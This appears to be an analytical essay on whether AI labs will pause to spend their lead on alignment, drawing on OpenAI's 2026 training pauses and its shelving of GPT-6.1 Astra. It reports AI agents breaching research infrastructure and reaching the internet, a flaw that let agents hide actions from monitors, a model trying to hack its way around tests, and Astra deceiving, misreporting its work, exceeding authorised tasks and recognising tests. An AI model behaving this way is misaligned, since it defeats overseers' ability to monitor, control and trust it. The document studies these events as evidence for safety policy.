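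The two proposals also address different people. Greenblatt and Larsen advise one company with a short lead, which can't recover a month it uses early. Christiano's lectures also cover shared safety standards and international coordination, and if every developer slowed down together, nobody would lose a lead. Extra time may also be more useful now than later for the kind of work he has in mind, because security reviews, laws and inspections depend on people and institutions, so a company would gain less by waiting for better AI to do them.

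### OpenAI's training pauses

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume.

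OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and other research and product work continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

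OpenAI spent much of the time isolating its training environments from one another and from the internet, and extending automated monitoring of its models. The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If a leader monitored all its AI researchers at that rate, the same chips could run about 17% fewer copies. With the earlier values of λ, the running example would produce 53 to 55 months of progress instead of 60, a modest loss in exchange for catching sabotage.

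OpenAI put some of the effort into alignment. It applied its alignment training to more stages of its reinforcement learning, and moved safety and alignment projects into the new environments first. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety, but OpenAI's own account doesn't include the number of people or chips it moved.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. On very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so the result is weak evidence of what two weeks can achieve. The result is also less reliable because Astra could often recognise tests.

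The second pause followed on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (dates from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

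OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company relied on, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training without internet access. Outsiders had not confirmed all of its repairs by late October. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

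Companies kept competing. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*). OpenAI had released two models of its own, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

### Why security repairs are weak evidence

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI had been two or three months ahead and had stopped everything, the pauses would have used up roughly 30 to 40% of its lead. At a tenfold speedup, 25 days of alignment research would have produced about eight months of progress.

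However, OpenAI mostly did not use the time that way. Both times it restricted the tools of its most capable models, which would have to do the alignment research in a planned pause. The AI agents that did work in September were looking for weaknesses in the company's own security. In August OpenAI did delay its largest training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests. The restart on 1 October followed security tests, repairs and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems.

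Even a company that cares only about staying ahead would stop for repairs like these, because agents that break into other people's systems expose it to lawsuits and regulatory action and could damage its research. After the repairs, it can train more capable systems with less risk of interruption. Pausing to spend a lead on alignment doesn't benefit the company in this way, and the pause may have to last months while rivals gain on it.

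The pauses are still some evidence that companies are willing to delay frontier research. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and no law required it to stop. Its staff also now know how to halt and restart a large training run, which they would need to do in a longer pause.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the model's own behaviour prompted it. The company had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task.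 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and continue training the same underlying model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market listing, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than originally planned. After the extra time, the model still tended to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

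The delay probably cost OpenAI some sales, but a company can delay a release without stopping its capabilities research. It can keep improving the model and using it internally while withholding it from rivals, so the delay could even lengthen its lead.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen people with knowledge of the companies' discussions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said their unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on the market, but harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Only stopping training would spend a lead, and neither company had announced that it would do either for its next generation of models.

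Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed one stage of pretraining to strengthen its safeguards and had temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. Both measures are more like OpenAI's pauses than a period set aside for alignment research. Two days before the Axios report, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that week.

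### What companies promised

OpenAI made the clearest promise of resources for alignment when it pledged a fifth of its compute to its Superalignment team. Fortune reported that the team never received it, which is a bad sign for a plan that depends on a company moving most of its chips to safety at the height of a race. The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute then grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, the promised amount would have been about 0.3% of the total three years later. OpenAI's August and September posts give the cost of monitoring, but not the share of compute that alignment research receives now.

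Commitments to stop have also been weaker than commitments to test. OpenAI (2023) described a board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The board did not deal with earlier decisions about whether to train a model. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went further because they applied to training.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable requirements. A leading company is most likely to use such a clause when a rival is close behind and its short lead is about to run out.

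In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both called for slower AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". But on 29 September Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, published "You can't do safety from second place". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists her piece alongside the letter. The two views are consistent if Anthropic supports a slowdown only when rivals join in, but that position gives little reason to expect it to spend its own lead while rivals keep going.

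Pausing while competitors continue will probably also become harder. Rodriguez estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. Once AI does all the work of AI research, they might make several months' progress during a one-month pause. The pauses of 2026 therefore set companies back less than a pause at the roadmap's threshold would, and a company that accepted the first kind might refuse the second.

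Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks the ideal time to slow down has passed and the most useful time left is now. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says that fewer than ten people, counting the heads of the AI companies and a few national leaders, could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. He adds that none of the company heads want to hear the argument for acting alone.
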